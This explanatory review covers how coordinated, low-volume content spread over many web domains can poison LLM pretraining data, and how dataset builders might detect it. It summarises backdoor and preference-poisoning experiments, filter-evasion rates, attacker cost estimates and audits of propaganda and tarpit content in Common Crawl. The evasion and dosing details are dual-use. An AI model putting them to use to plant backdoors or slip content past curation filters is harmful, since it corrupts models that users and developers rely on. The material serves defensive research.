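# Detecting coordinated low-volume content across many web domains when building training datasets

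## Web crawls, training data and campaigns spread over many domains

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, learn from very large collections of text, much of it from the public web. Programs called crawlers download pages from millions of websites. Developers then clean the pages and train on what remains, so anyone who can publish a web page has some chance of adding to what a model learns. Someone who wants a model to favour a brand, repeat a false claim or misbehave when it meets a certain phrase can try to influence it this way, and can be cautious by putting only a few pages on each of many websites. No single site then looks unusual, and probably no single page does either. Developers would have to compare pages from different sites to notice anything, and most of the usual cleaning steps don't do this.

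### Common Crawl, hosts and domains

The best-known public source of crawled pages is Common Crawl, a small California nonprofit that has archived parts of the web since 2008 and gives the archive away. In *Training Data for the Price of a Sandwich*, a study for the Mozilla Foundation, Baack (2024) examined 47 text-generating models from 2019 to October 2023 and found that at least 30 had used a filtered version of the archive. Common Crawl releases a new crawl roughly every month. *August 2026 Crawl Archive Now Available* (Paris, Nagel and colleagues, 2026) reports 2.14 billion pages from 40.2 million hosts across 33.1 million registered domains. The October crawl was about the same size, at 2.16 billion pages by Common Crawl's count. Each crawl covers far less than the whole web and is not a fair sample of it, because the crawler favours domains that other sites link to often (Baack, 2024).

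A page is one document at one web address. A host is the full site name in that address, such as en.wikipedia.org, and the registered domain is the part that somebody pays for, here wikipedia.org. An owner can add hosts under a domain almost for free, so counting hosts can make one person's sites look like the work of many people. On blogging services, counting registered domains groups unrelated writers together. *Common Crawl × Hugging Face Storage Buckets*, a guide to querying the archive, counts every blog on Google's Blogger service towards the single domain blogspot.com, although thousands of unrelated people write there.

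### One page's way into a training set

When Common Crawl's crawler fetches a page, it saves a record in WARC format, a standard for web archives. The sample record in Common Crawl's *Get Started* contains the HTML source as the server sent it, the response headers, the server's IP address and the time of the fetch to the second. Common Crawl also derives two smaller kinds of file from these records. WAT files hold metadata such as the page's title and links, and WET files hold plain text with the page's address and the date. Common Crawl's *URL Index* documents a table with one row per capture. Its columns include the host, the registered domain, the fetch time and a digest, a short fingerprint that lets users spot identical content.

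At this stage a dataset builder has about as much evidence as they will ever get from the pipeline, but it already has gaps. The crawler does not run JavaScript, so it misses any text that a script loads after the page is fetched. This limit matters in *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026), an audit of the archive by DFRLab, a research lab at the Atlantic Council. The fetch time gives only the latest possible date of publication, so the pump review may have been online for years before the crawler fetched it.

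Next, a text extraction program strips menus, adverts and markup and leaves the main text. *The FineWeb Datasets* (Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues, 2024) extracted text from the WARC files because the ready-made WET text contained too many menus, and its test models improved as a result. A pipeline built this way discards the source code after extraction, along with the links, the page template and any publisher ID, an advertising or analytics account code that can reveal common control of several sites. The publication date is often lost too. The pipeline in *CORTEX* (2026) runs a second extraction program partly because Resiliparse, a popular choice, does not recover dates reliably. Extractor settings also affect what is kept. *RefinedGAW* (2026), a German academic web dataset, ran its extractor with comments switched off, which should remove most reader comments below articles.

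Developers then filter the crawled pages. *Olmo 3* (2025) gives document counts for each stage of the Allen Institute for AI's pipeline. The team started with 252.6 billion documents from 104 crawls. It first dropped those with addresses on a blocklist of spam and adult sites, then those that were too short, too long, full of symbols, internally repetitive or full of stock spam phrases, and then those that were not in English. After a final set of sentence-level rules, 38.8 billion documents remained. Only the blocklist uses the address, so the pump review passes or fails the later filters on its own wording.

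Duplicate removal is the one routine step that does compare pages. In the Olmo 3 pipeline, deleting exact copies left 12.8 billion documents, deleting near-duplicates left 9.8 billion, and cutting repeated passages brought the pool to 9.7 billion. Other teams put the exact-copy step first and lose a similar share. Reflection, a company that trains open-weight models, went from 245 billion HTML pages to 97 billion in this way, according to its *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), and the builders of *CuraWeb* (2026) went from 184.9 billion documents to 41.4 billion. (Reflection's "domain partitioning", incidentally, has nothing to do with web addresses. "Domain" there means a subject area such as maths or code, as it does in many machine-learning papers.)

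If forty sites carry the same pump review, the Olmo 3 near-duplicate step keeps the most recently crawled copy and the FineWeb pipeline keeps a random one. Both reduce a crude campaign to one document, which is a useful side effect. But the surviving copy has only one address, so the record of the other thirty-nine domains is lost. Builders can avoid this loss, as *RefinedGAW* did when it reduced 786 million extracted documents to 111 million unique texts and kept a summary of each text's addresses, timestamps and number of captures.

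After removing duplicates, developers use classifiers to score the remaining documents for topic and quality. They then choose a mixture and convert it into tokens, the word fragments that a model reads. Reflection links every stretch of tokens to its source document, so a later audit can at least trace where a passage came from.

| Stage | Domain | Fetch time | Source code |
|---|---|---|---|
| WARC record | yes | yes | yes |
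| URL index | yes | yes | no, but each row points to the WARC record |
| WET text | yes, within the address | yes | no |
| After extraction and filters | usually, in a field beside the text | usually | no |
| After duplicate removal | often only for the surviving copy | often only for the surviving copy | no |
| Training sequences | only through a link to the source document | only through such a link | no |

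The losses are partly reversible for Common Crawl data, because anyone who still has a page's address and fetch time can look up the capture and read the HTML again. Reflection bought part of its web data from private crawling firms, and outsiders cannot access the raw files for that part.

### What low volume means

Three quantities describe a campaign: its total pages, the number of domains that carry them, and the pages per domain. A low-volume campaign has few pages in total and very few on each domain. For example, a campaign might put 300 pages on 150 domains, two on each. The average domain in the August 2026 crawl contributed about 65 pages, and many must have contributed far fewer, so two pages on a domain don't stand out. All 300 pages together make up about one in seven million of the pages in that crawl.

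Such totals could still do harm, because a model may not need to see a claim millions of times. Souly and colleagues (2025) found that about 250 documents can be enough to plant a backdoor, a hidden reaction to a trigger phrase. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues, 2026) bases its estimates of an attacker's effort on that result.

Ordinary spam is often concentrated on one domain. DFRLab found roughly 40,000 archived pages from a single English-language domain of the Pravda network, a group of pro-Kremlin websites. Counting pages per domain can reveal a site like that, and one blocklist entry removes it. If a campaign places two pages on each of 150 domains, page counts don't reveal it, and blocking it requires 150 correct entries that nobody has yet.

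### Owned sites and borrowed sites

In an owned-domain campaign, the actor registers, buys or runs the websites. This costs money and leaves traces outside the text, such as registration dates close together, a shared server, the same publisher ID in the source code, and links between the sites. The traces are weaker when the actor buys expired domains, because an old domain can come with links and a history from an innocent previous owner. Carlini and colleagues demonstrated this route in 2024 for datasets distributed as lists of web addresses.

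In third-party injection, the actor places text on other people's websites. Graf and colleagues study public comments, which an automated browser can post in bulk. The domain's age, owner, server and links are genuine, but they describe the victim's site and so don't help detect the injected text. Blocking the domain would also penalize the victim. Detection therefore has to rely mainly on the text and its timing.

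A crawl seldom shows when a comment was posted, but comparing two captures of the same page can narrow the time to the interval between them. Graf and colleagues suggest comparing captures across crawls for this reason. About 0.7 billion of the addresses in the August 2026 crawl were new to Common Crawl, so only roughly two thirds of the pages have an earlier capture to compare. That capture may be from the previous month or from years before, so the timing can be imprecise.

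### Why filters for single pages may miss a campaign

Filters usually score each document separately. If a campaign's pages are fluent, of normal length and on an ordinary topic, they score like ordinary pages, and a stricter threshold removes innocent pages along with them. A single favourable pump review is unremarkable, but 150 unrelated sites publishing one in the same month, all with the same odd claim about a competitor, might indicate a campaign. No function of a single document can detect that pattern. Graf and colleagues similarly observe that current curation filters work on individual documents and were not designed to find planted text.

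Duplicate removal compares the wording of documents, so an actor can evade it by varying the wording enough. FineWeb's program, for example, breaks each page into overlapping five-word sequences and computes 112 hashes from them, in 14 groups of 8. Two pages count as duplicates if all 8 hashes agree in at least one group. If *s* is the share of sequences that the two pages have in common, the chance of a match is 1 − (1 − *s*⁸)¹⁴. This is about 77% for pages that share three quarters of their sequences and about 5% for pages that share half, and a careful paraphrase shares far less than half.

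Deduplication also has practical gaps. Penedo and colleagues removed duplicates within each crawl separately, because doing it across all 96 crawls at once barely helped. They suspect that the gain comes from deleting enormous clusters of copies, and that thinning out clusters of fewer than about a hundred can even do harm. A low-volume campaign would fall in that smaller range. The Olmo 3 team split its collection into 32 parts and looked for near-duplicates within each part, so similar pages in different parts were never compared. The team also cites earlier evidence that a high number of copies is a weak sign of *good* quality. A builder who acted on that would rate a repeated campaign text somewhat higher.

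### Three older fields that compare sources

Researchers who study coordinated accounts on social media have worked on a similar problem for years, and Graf and colleagues compare their attacker to the operator of a social-media botnet. The social-media researchers look for accounts that act too much alike, for example by sharing the same links, using the same phrases or posting within seconds of each other. Their data includes a stable account name on every post, exact posting times and often a long history per account. Some also had lists of accounts that a platform had already removed to check their results against. A crawl, however, has domains instead of accounts and fetch times instead of posting times.

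Search engines rank a page partly by the links that point to it, so spammers seeking commercial gain built groups of sites that link to one another. Search-engine researchers looked for unnatural patterns in the web graph, the network that hyperlinks form, using large crawls and, in some cases, sites that human reviewers had labelled as spam. Such graphs are still available, and Common Crawl's for June to August 2026 has 119.7 million domains and 2.5 billion links between them. Someone targeting a training set may have less reason to build links, because their pages need no search ranking. But the crawler favours well-linked domains, which still gives them some reason to do so.

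Journalists and security researchers try to find out who runs a website by looking up registration records, servers and publisher IDs. They usually start from one suspicious site and look for related sites by hand. Crawls include IP addresses and source code, at least until text extraction, but lack much of what these investigators use, especially registration records.

### False positive rate and precision

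Any of these methods will sometimes flag content that isn't part of a campaign. The false positive rate is the share of such content that a detector flags, and precision is the share of flagged items that do belong to a campaign. When campaigns are rare, a detector can have a very low false positive rate and still have low precision.

Suppose a campaign uses 200 of the 33.1 million domains in a crawl, and a detector finds 180 of them with a false positive rate of 0.1%. The detector would also flag about 33,100 innocent domains, so only 180 of the 33,280 flagged domains would belong to the campaign, a precision of about 0.5%. To reach 50% precision while still finding those 180, it could wrongly flag only about one in 184,000 innocent domains.

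The harm from these false alarms depends on how the list is used. The odds are too poor to justify accusing a website's owner. A dataset builder who leaves out the flagged domains loses about a thousandth of all domains. That is small next to the 84.6% of documents that the Olmo 3 filters discard, but it could matter more if the false alarms are concentrated in one kind of site, such as local newspapers that print the same agency copy.

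## Experiments on planted text: how little is enough and how much survives filtering

A detector is useful to a dataset builder only if it can find a campaign about as small as the smallest one that works. Training experiments give some idea of that size. Researchers add a known amount of planted text to an otherwise clean dataset, train a model on the mixture, and compare it with a model trained without the planted text. They measure the amount in documents or tokens rather than domains, since a model usually trains on text without its web address. An actor who needs 250 documents could put them all on one domain or spread them over 250 domains, and the experiments give no reason to expect a different effect.

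### Share of the data or number of documents

Earlier work measured planted text as a share of the training data. In *Persistent Pre-training Poisoning of LLMs*, Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained models of 604 million to 7 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) on 100 billion tokens each, and tested four attacks that used planted text. Three were backdoors, in which a trigger was meant to make the model produce gibberish, repeat its private instructions, or comply with a harmful request. The fourth had no trigger and was meant to make the model prefer one product to another or get a simple fact wrong. They then tuned each model on example conversations and preferred answers, as developers do to turn a text predictor into a chatbot. When planted text made up 0.1% of the tokens, every attack except the one for harmful compliance still had a measurable effect after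 tuning. The gibberish backdoor persisted even at 0.001%.

For a model trained on ten trillion tokens, a dose of 0.1% means ten billion tokens of planted text, which is not low-volume. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, tested whether the amount of planted text needed grows with the size of the dataset. They trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters on about 20 tokens per parameter, so the largest had over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. Each dataset also included 100, 250 or 500 documents that taught a gibberish backdoor. Counting repeats and some smaller models trained on half or double the usual amount of text, they trained 72 models.

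They judged success by perplexity, a measure of how improbable a text's words are. A rise of 50 after the trigger already means noticeably worse output. At every model size, the rise exceeded 200 with 250 documents, while the backdoor failed with 100. The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, which is 0.0035% of the smallest model's data and 0.00016% of the largest's. This more than twentyfold drop in share made almost no difference to the backdoor's success.

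The two papers disagree less than it seems, because both sets of results fit a threshold of a few hundred thousand tokens for this kind of backdoor. Zhang and colleagues trained every model on the same 100 billion tokens, so their design couldn't show whether the share or the amount of planted text mattered. Their 0.001% dose was a million tokens, which clearly worked, and their next dose down was 100,000 tokens, which did not clearly work. In the later experiment, 420,000 tokens worked and about 168,000 did not.

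Souly and colleagues found the same pattern for a second behaviour, a switch from English to German, when they resumed training an existing model with 6.9 billion parameters. They also found it in fine-tuning, a later and much smaller round of training. However, the number of planted examples needed is probably not perfectly constant. In the fine-tuning experiments of *Homeopathic Learning* (2026), 1,500 planted examples had a strong effect however much clean data the researchers added, up to 400,000 examples. With only 500 planted examples, extra clean data weakened the effect, so dilution seems to matter close to the threshold. Souly and colleagues' finding also concerns planted behaviours; *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* (2026) still measures the dose as a share of the data when an actor just wants to make a model worse in general.

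### Harder behaviours and later tuning

Souly and colleagues did not test models above 13 billion parameters, complicated behaviours, or realistic tuning after the main training. They did run a simplified tuning test, which almost eliminated the language-switching backdoor. But the examples in that test taught the model to answer German questions in English, which is nearly the opposite of what the backdoor does. A developer who doesn't know about a backdoor is unlikely to have examples that counter it so directly. The gibberish backdoor in Zhang and colleagues' experiments easily survived more ordinary tuning.

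Complicated behaviours seem to need far more text. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) planted a backdoor meant to make agents, which are models that carry out tasks on a computer, issue a harmful command when a trigger appeared. They trained models of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters from scratch and put each through a full, clean tuning process. At a dose of 0.1%, about half a million short documents, and with an ordinary-looking piece of text as the trigger, the 4-billion model issued the command at least once in 32 tries on 92.7% of the test prompts. The figure was 51.9% for the 1.7-billion model and 13.1% for the 0.6-billion model.

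With 250 documents the rate was zero at every size. With 2,500 it was at most 1.4%. With 50,000 it ranged from 0.6% to 20.8% in no clear order, but each of these low-dose figures comes from a single training run, so little can be concluded from their order. These documents averaged only about 200 tokens, so 250 of them contained roughly an eighth as much text as the 250 documents in the earlier experiment. But 2,500 of them contained slightly more text than those earlier 250 and still had very little effect.

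Hu and colleagues also compared two styles of planted document. Ordinary prose that stated the trigger rule as a fact worked far better than transcripts that demonstrated it (92.7% against 3.2% in the largest model). The more effective documents would be hard to filter by format because they looked like normal technical writing. They also varied in topic and style, so near-duplicate removal is unlikely to catch them.

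### How many planted comments reach a dataset

In all of these experiments, the researchers put the planted text directly into the training data, whereas a real actor would have to find a way to get it there. Anthropic, which took part in the 250-document study, says in its summary that attackers were already limited mainly by access to the dataset, rather than by the number of examples they could insert.

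Graf and colleagues estimated how hard that step is for public comments. Their method, HalfLife, gives the probability that text aimed at a random crawled page ends up in the finished dataset. It is a product of three probabilities, each of which applies only to pages that passed the one before:

P(included) = P(page can take the text) × P(extracted text contains it) × P(page passes the filters)

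For the first factor, they looked for signs of a comment section in 181,857 pages from Common Crawl's December 2025 crawl and found them on 3.4%. For the second, they replaced real comments in saved pages with planted ones, without posting anything on live websites, and ran a standard extraction program, which kept the planted comment in 71.9% of cases. For the third, they applied the Olmo 3 filters to the remaining pages. The general rules passed 28.8% of these pages, the English-language rules passed 40.4% of those, and the quality classifier passed 47.1% of those, so 5.5% passed all three. Multiplying the three factors gives 0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055, or about 0.13%.

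An actor who wants *n* surviving documents has to try about *n* pages divided by this probability. For 250 documents, that is 250 / 0.0013, or roughly 190,000 pages.

| Stage | Share that passes | Pages left |
|---|---|---|
| Random crawled pages | – | 190,000 |
| Page has a comment section | 3.4% | 6,500 |
| Extracted text contains the comment | 71.9% | 4,600 |
| Page passes general rules | 28.8% | 1,300 |
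| Page passes English-language rules | 40.4% | 540 |
| Page passes quality classifier | 47.1% | 250 |

Most of the 190,000 pages have no comment section, so the actor would post only about 6,500 comments. All of them would be in the raw crawl, but only 250 would be in the finished dataset. A detector run on the raw crawl would therefore have about 26 times as many of the campaign's pages to compare as one run on the finished dataset. This is a fairly strong reason to run detection on the raw crawl, where the page source is also still available.

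The estimate could be too low or too high. In a separate count by Graf and colleagues, at most 23% of the pages with comments accepted them without an account, and an actor limited to those would have to try about 800,000 pages. Some sites also block automated posting in ways that a saved page doesn't reveal, and the crawler has to return after the comment is posted. On the other hand, an actor who avoids pages that the filters would reject needs fewer attempts than one who picks pages at random. Other developers' pipelines will give different numbers.

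Whether a comment survives filtering seems to depend mostly on the page around it. Graf and colleagues found that 7.2% of pages with their natural comments passed the filters, compared with 5.5% of pages with planted comments, a difference they do not consider significant. Having a language model revise the planted comments over several rounds, using the filter results as feedback, did not significantly increase survival. The first two filter steps together passed 11.6% of the pages with planted comments, not far below the 15.4% of all documents that passed similar steps in the Olmo 3 pipeline. Duplicate removal made no difference, presumably because it compares whole documents and each comment was in a different one.

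None of this applies directly to a campaign on domains the actor owns, because the actor writes the whole page and can check it against the public filters beforehand. A much larger share of pages may therefore survive filtering, but Graf and colleagues did not estimate that share.

### Adverts, gibberish and fluent claims

Programmatic advertising uses automated auctions to fill the advertising space on a page. Graf and colleagues found that it fails at the second factor as a way to put text on other people's websites. They found no text adverts in over a million advertising slots on 330,567 crawled pages. About 93% of the slots were empty placeholders, because a script fetches the advert only when someone opens the page and Common Crawl's crawler doesn't run scripts. When they revisited 10,000 pages with a browser that runs scripts, most slots filled, but usually with a separate frame whose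 contents never become part of the page's own text. The few slots with readable text contained topic suggestions from Google or stray code, not text written by an advertiser.

Some kinds of planted text are much easier to detect from their wording than others. *Winter Soldier* (2025) used an optimisation program to craft texts that teach a model a secret response without containing it, and an off-the-shelf quality classifier marked all of them as low quality. But *Anti-AI in the Wild* (2026) ran three published collections of planted text through several curation pipelines, and they passed at rates within 6.4 percentage points of their clean counterparts.

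Some developers also have a language model rewrite web pages into cleaner prose before training. Graf and colleagues tested what this does to planted text. Gibberish survived in 1.2% of documents, while a claim that one brand is better than another survived in 65.3%. In documents that paired a trigger with harmful answers, the answers survived in 70% of cases and the trigger in only 6.7%. Rewriting may therefore be a decent defence against backdoors that depend on an odd string, but it is a poor defence against persuasive claims in ordinary language.

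The figure of 190,000 pages is less reliable than it looks, because it combines results from two kinds of text that nobody has tested together. The 250 documents that worked averaged 1,680 tokens, much of it gibberish, while the planted comments were fluent and averaged 37.5 words, or perhaps 50 tokens. If the amount of text matters more than the number of documents, an actor would need about 8,400 surviving comments to match the total length of those documents, and would have to try more than six million pages.

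### Shifting a preference

A favourable pump review has no trigger, and its author wants to shift the model's answers for every user. Graf and colleagues tested this aim too. They trained models of 65 million to 1.3 billion parameters on about 40 tokens per parameter, mixing in short texts that favoured one side of three well-known pairs (Citroën and Renault, Boeing and Airbus, Pfizer and Moderna). They then gave each model held-out pairs of statements, identical except that the names were swapped, and recorded how often it rated the statement favouring the planted side as more likely. Clean models did so in 51% to 57% of cases. The table shows the change in this rate, in percentage points, for planted texts written as chat transcripts, before and after tuning on clean conversations.

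| Model size | Before tuning: 0.001% | 0.01% | 0.1% | After tuning: 0.001% | 0.01% | 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 65M | +3.0 | +9.5 | +18.6 | +1.8 | +5.5 | +7.4 |
| 150M | +4.7 | +16.0 | +20.1 | +3.1 | +5.3 | +5.6 |
| 260M | +6.5 | +15.1 | +19.6 | +4.2 | +2.9 | +4.9 |
| 709M | +11.1 | +17.6 | +20.7 | +1.5 | +2.7 | +0.9 |
| 1.3B | +11.2 | +18.7 | +19.0 | +2.3 | +3.3 | +2.6 |

Before tuning, larger models look more vulnerable at the lowest dose, but most of the difference disappears when models are compared by the amount of planted text rather than its share of the data. At the same share, the largest model had 20 times as much planted text as the smallest. The 65M model at 0.01% had about 260,000 planted tokens and shifted by 9.5 points, while the 1.3B model at 0.001% had about 520,000 and shifted by 11.2. With 2.6 million tokens the 65M model shifted by 18.6 points, and with 5.2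 million the 1.3B model shifted by 18.7. So amount rather than share seems to matter for preferences as well, at least in untuned models. The effect rises gradually, without the sharp threshold of the gibberish backdoor. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) found a similar gradual rise in fine-tuning, where a model's rate of belief in false facts went from 0.08 with one document per fact to 0.28 with 100 and only 0.32 with 500.

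Tuning removes most of the shift, and more of it in larger models. At the 0.1% dose, 7.4 of the original 18.6 points remained in the 65M model, and 2.6 of 19.0 remained in the 1.3B model. A hundredfold increase in the dose made no clear difference in the tuned 1.3B model. With only 20 held-out statement pairs for each pair of names, shifts of two or three points may be noise. When the planted texts had no question-and-answer labels, and so looked most like ordinary comments, the 1.3B model ended up 0.3 points below the clean one.

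Tuning may not make large models safe from planted text. Zhang and colleagues found that planted preferences and factual errors persisted through tuning in models of up to 7 billion parameters, at the same 0.1% share, though with different tuning data and a larger amount of planted text. *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice* describes an experiment by Alber and colleagues in which medical misinformation making up 0.001% of the training data raised harmful completions by 4.8% and left scores on standard tests unchanged. Hu and colleagues' agent backdoor became stronger as models grew larger, even after tuning. How model size affects what survives tuning is still unsettled, and the effect may well differ between backdoors and preferences.

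The doses may differ because a rare trigger phrase appears almost nowhere outside the planted documents, while a preference between Boeing and Airbus has to compete with everything else on the web about the two companies. If so, an obscure pump maker, with little written about it, would be much easier to promote than a famous brand. Graf and colleagues used only famous names, so the commercial campaigns that seem most likely may need smaller doses than theirs.

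### The size of campaign to look for

A sensible, cautious detection target for a dataset builder is 250 documents. This is the smallest number known to work in full training runs, though only for simple backdoors in models without realistic tuning. Persuasion through comments probably takes a larger campaign. Shifting an untuned model by about ten points took 260,000 to 520,000 tokens, or 5,000 to 10,000 surviving comments. At the HalfLife rates, an actor would have to post 130,000 to 260,000 comments for that many to survive, which would give a detector far more evidence than a 250-document campaign. However, on domains the actor owns, the same amount of text fits into 260 to 520 pages of a thousand tokens each. If long pages work as well as many short ones, which these experiments did not test, a campaign of a few hundred pages on a few hundred domains could matter for persuasion too.

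These experiments all show that a certain amount of planted text is enough to change a model of a certain size when researchers place the text at random in a dataset and control everything else. The largest model had 13 billion parameters, and Anthropic says it is unclear whether the pattern holds for bigger ones. The experiments also can't show whether anyone has done this to a deployed model. Finding that out requires searching for planted text in the crawls that developers use.

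## Audits of real crawls: what planted content has been found

Researchers auditing a crawl start with known material, such as a list of propaganda websites, and search for it in the crawl or in a dataset made from it. Searching Common Crawl is easy because anyone can query its index by domain. Connecting an archived page to a model takes more evidence, because the capture may contain no text, a filter may have removed it, or the developer may not have used that crawl. Four audits published in 2026 found propaganda, state media or deliberately faulty text in crawls and datasets, but they provide much less evidence of how far this material has influenced models.

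### Pravda, Glassbridge and Doppelgänger in Common Crawl

The Pravda network publishes little or no original content. Its roughly 150 sites republish material from Russian state media and pro-Kremlin influencers, according to Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025). Some of these sites are subdomains of one registered domain, news-pravda.com, so the network has fewer registered domains than sites.

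DFRLab found that Common Crawl held 37 articles from the English-language site in November 2024 and about 40,000 a year later. The site's list of pages grew much faster, so the archive has only part of the site. DFRLab thinks that the site's crawler instructions and page list made it easy to archive, and that Common Crawl's crawler probably began to treat the domain as more valuable.

The 40,000 Pravda pages far outnumber the 250 documents that planted a simple backdoor in the training experiments, but they are ordinary propaganda articles, not backdoor documents. Even if all of them were in one crawl, they would make up about one page in 50,000. DFRLab expects that they will "almost certainly" skew models' answers on Russian foreign policy, but it did not test this. It may be right about subjects that few other people write about, but on most subjects Pravda repeats sources that are already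 in training data in much larger amounts. In *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries*, Li, Haider and colleagues (2026) counted 8.26 million English pages from Russian state media in FineWeb, about 200 times the Pravda figure, though their count includes repeats from different crawls.

DFRLab also looked for Glassbridge, a group of Chinese public relations firms that distribute state media under other names. Google's threat researchers described it in 2024. Common Crawl had archived many of its sites, but the pages DFRLab checked contained no article text, because the articles load by script. Counting captures alone would have made the campaign look successful. Press releases on the same domains load without a script, and their text was archived.

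The third operation was Doppelgänger, a long-running Russian influence campaign. One of its sites, Reliable Russian News, had nearly 10,000 archived pages by the end of 2023, so DFRLab could also test whether a model had learned their content.

### Testing whether a model has memorised a page

In a text-completion test, DFRLab gave the opening sentence of an article to Llama 3.1 405B Base, a large model from Meta, and checked whether the model continued with the article's own words. A base model has not been tuned as a chatbot, so it continues whatever text it receives. A tuned chatbot might refuse or answer in its own style, which would hide what it had memorised.

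The model reproduced a January 2023 article from RT, the Russian state broadcaster, almost word for word. The article made a false claim about American biological laboratories in Ukraine, and Common Crawl had captured it at least 17 times that year. The model also completed a press release from the Chinese state broadcaster CGTN and generated the correct phone numbers from announcements by firms linked to Glassbridge. Nobody could guess a phone number from context, so these results are good evidence that the text was in the model's training data. They don't show which sites the text came from, since news articles and press releases often appear on many sites.

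It could not reproduce anything from Reliable Russian News. DFRLab concludes that archiving alone does not get a page into a model. That is surely true in general, but the failed test is weak evidence for it, because models tend to memorise passages that appear many times in their training data. A page that appeared only once would probably fail the test too, and thousands of such pages could still shift a model's answers without any one of them being recoverable. The test is therefore not well suited to low-volume campaigns.

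DFRLab could not run the test on Pravda because Llama 3.1's training data ends in December 2023, before the network published most of its articles, and developers have released few other base models of that size.

A comparison group makes this kind of test more informative. Waight, Yang and colleagues (*State media control influences large language models*, 2026) gave commercial models the first ten words of 20-word phrases typical of Chinese state-coordinated media. The models completed between 3% and almost 10% of the phrases, a rate at least as high as for common phrases from the Chinese web. The researchers estimated that the state phrases were harder to guess than the common ones, so greater predictability doesn't explain the result. The rates were substantially higher when the team repeated the test on current models. But state media phrases appear on a great many websites, and the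 test can't identify which sites a model learned them from.

### Output of poisoning services and crawler tarpits

Some people plant text to obstruct AI training rather than to promote a claim. The Poison Fountain service generates text and code with deliberate errors. Website owners can set up their servers to forward a crawler's requests to the service, so that the crawler receives the faulty content from the owner's domain. If many owners did this, one source would supply text to many unrelated domains, much as a coordinated campaign does. Nepenthes and Iocaine are crawler tarpits, which serve crawlers endless generated pages to waste their time.

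*Anti-AI in the Wild* traced the output of such tools in Common Crawl. The researchers collected 173 possible addresses, mostly from Reddit discussions, and narrowed them to eight that users had publicly described as serving generated content. They looked these up in the six crawls from January to June 2026, downloaded every archived page and checked that it contained generated text.

| Address | Captures | Distinct documents |
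|---|---|---|
| Poison Fountain feed | 14 | 14 |
| Nepenthes maze | 511 | 495 |
| A blogger's self-built tarpit | 179 | 55 |
| Five other addresses | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 704 | 564 |

Of the five sites that failed, one blocked AI crawlers, another loaded its text by script, a third returned only "too many requests" errors, and a fourth served normal blog pages. The fifth was an independent site using Poison Fountain, and Common Crawl had no record of it. The tools' developers run all three addresses that did appear. The audit therefore found no case of Poison Fountain reaching the archive through somebody else's domain, but it checked only one such site.

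Of the three, only the Nepenthes maze had captures early enough to appear in FineWeb. The researchers searched two of FineWeb's crawls, which together contain more than 443 million documents, and found one page from the maze. Its fetch time matched the Common Crawl capture to the second. FineWeb's language filter had scored the page's nonsense text as English with 98.5% confidence. The researchers expected to find about one page, because their own copy of the FineWeb pipeline kept 3% of archived maze pages and the crawl containing the page held 34 of them.

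### Why the filters miss wrong content

The same team ran samples of each tool's output through four public pipelines. FineWeb, C4 and DCLM-baseline prepare web text, and StarCoder2 prepares source code. The table shows the share of documents that the pipelines kept.

| Sample | FineWeb | C4 | DCLM-baseline | StarCoder2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poison Fountain text | 13.0% | 50.8% | 0.1% | – |
| Nepenthes, built from web text | 6.7% | 3.6% | 2.0% | – |
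| Iocaine | 0.0% | 3.8% | 0.0% | – |
| Random Common Crawl pages | 8.7% | 15.3% | 0.2% | – |
| Real technical documentation | 0.3% | 55.3% | 0.2% | – |
| Poison Fountain code | – | – | – | 93.6% |
| Ordinary GitHub code | – | – | – | 95.0% |

Poison Fountain's text survives filtering less often than ordinary English pages in FineWeb and about as often in C4. Among the random pages that passed the language check, 33.2% survived FineWeb and 46.8% survived C4. Poison Fountain's text seems to do better than the average crawled page mainly because most crawled pages aren't in English.

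FineWeb's low figure is mostly due to a formatting rule that doesn't check whether a page's statements are true. A page passes this rule only if most of its words include at least one letter, and of the Poison Fountain documents that FineWeb rejected, 97.2% fell at this step. Most of the service's text imitates technical documentation, which is full of numbers and symbols. Genuine documentation breaks the rule even more often, and FineWeb removes almost all of it.

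Three annotators examined a sample of Poison Fountain code and found invented functions, misused functions, false facts or broken logic in 66.5% of it. The rate was nearly the same, 65.2%, among documents that passed StarCoder2's filters. Those filters check the form of code, such as line length and the share of ordinary characters, not whether it is correct, and nearly all of this code is well formed.

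In another test, the researchers rebuilt the blogger's tarpit, filled its pages with meaningless, randomly generated sentences and changed one feature of the layout at a time. FineWeb's filters passed 91.9% of the pages when each paragraph ended with a full stop, but 16.4% when the full stops were removed.

Trained classifiers did no better than fixed rules. The DCLM-baseline classifier, applied directly, scored 42.6% of Poison Fountain text above its threshold, compared with 11.2% of real English pages from the crawl. Such classifiers learn what useful pages tend to look like, so they give fluent technical prose high scores.

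Using a language model to check each page for errors is not yet reliable either. The team gave six models the same instructions as the human annotators. On a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement, the best model scored 0.57 against the human labels, while the humans scored 0.92 among themselves. The models were weakest on errors that can be noticed only by reading the whole document. Four of the six were open-weight models from 2025, and stronger models might do better. A favourable pump review would be even harder to catch this way because it may contain no factual errors.

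The researchers did not train any model on this output, so its effect is unknown. The 564 documents come from three tools and have no common message, so they may be too few and too varied to teach a model anything in particular.

### The dispute over "LLM grooming"

The American Sunlight Project, a Washington research group, uses the term "LLM grooming" for publishing material in the hope that language models will absorb it. Its report *A Pro-Russia Content Network Foreshadows the Automated Future of Info Ops* (2025) examined 108 new domains and subdomains of the Pravda network and concluded that the network was apparently built to flood language models. *A well-funded Moscow-based global ‘news’ network has infected Western artificial intelligence tools* (2025), from the misinformation-tracking company NewsGuard, goes further and describes a deliberate strategy aimed at AI models instead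 of human readers. According to The Decoder, NewsGuard tested ten chatbots on 15 false stories from the network and said that they repeated the stories in 33% of their answers.

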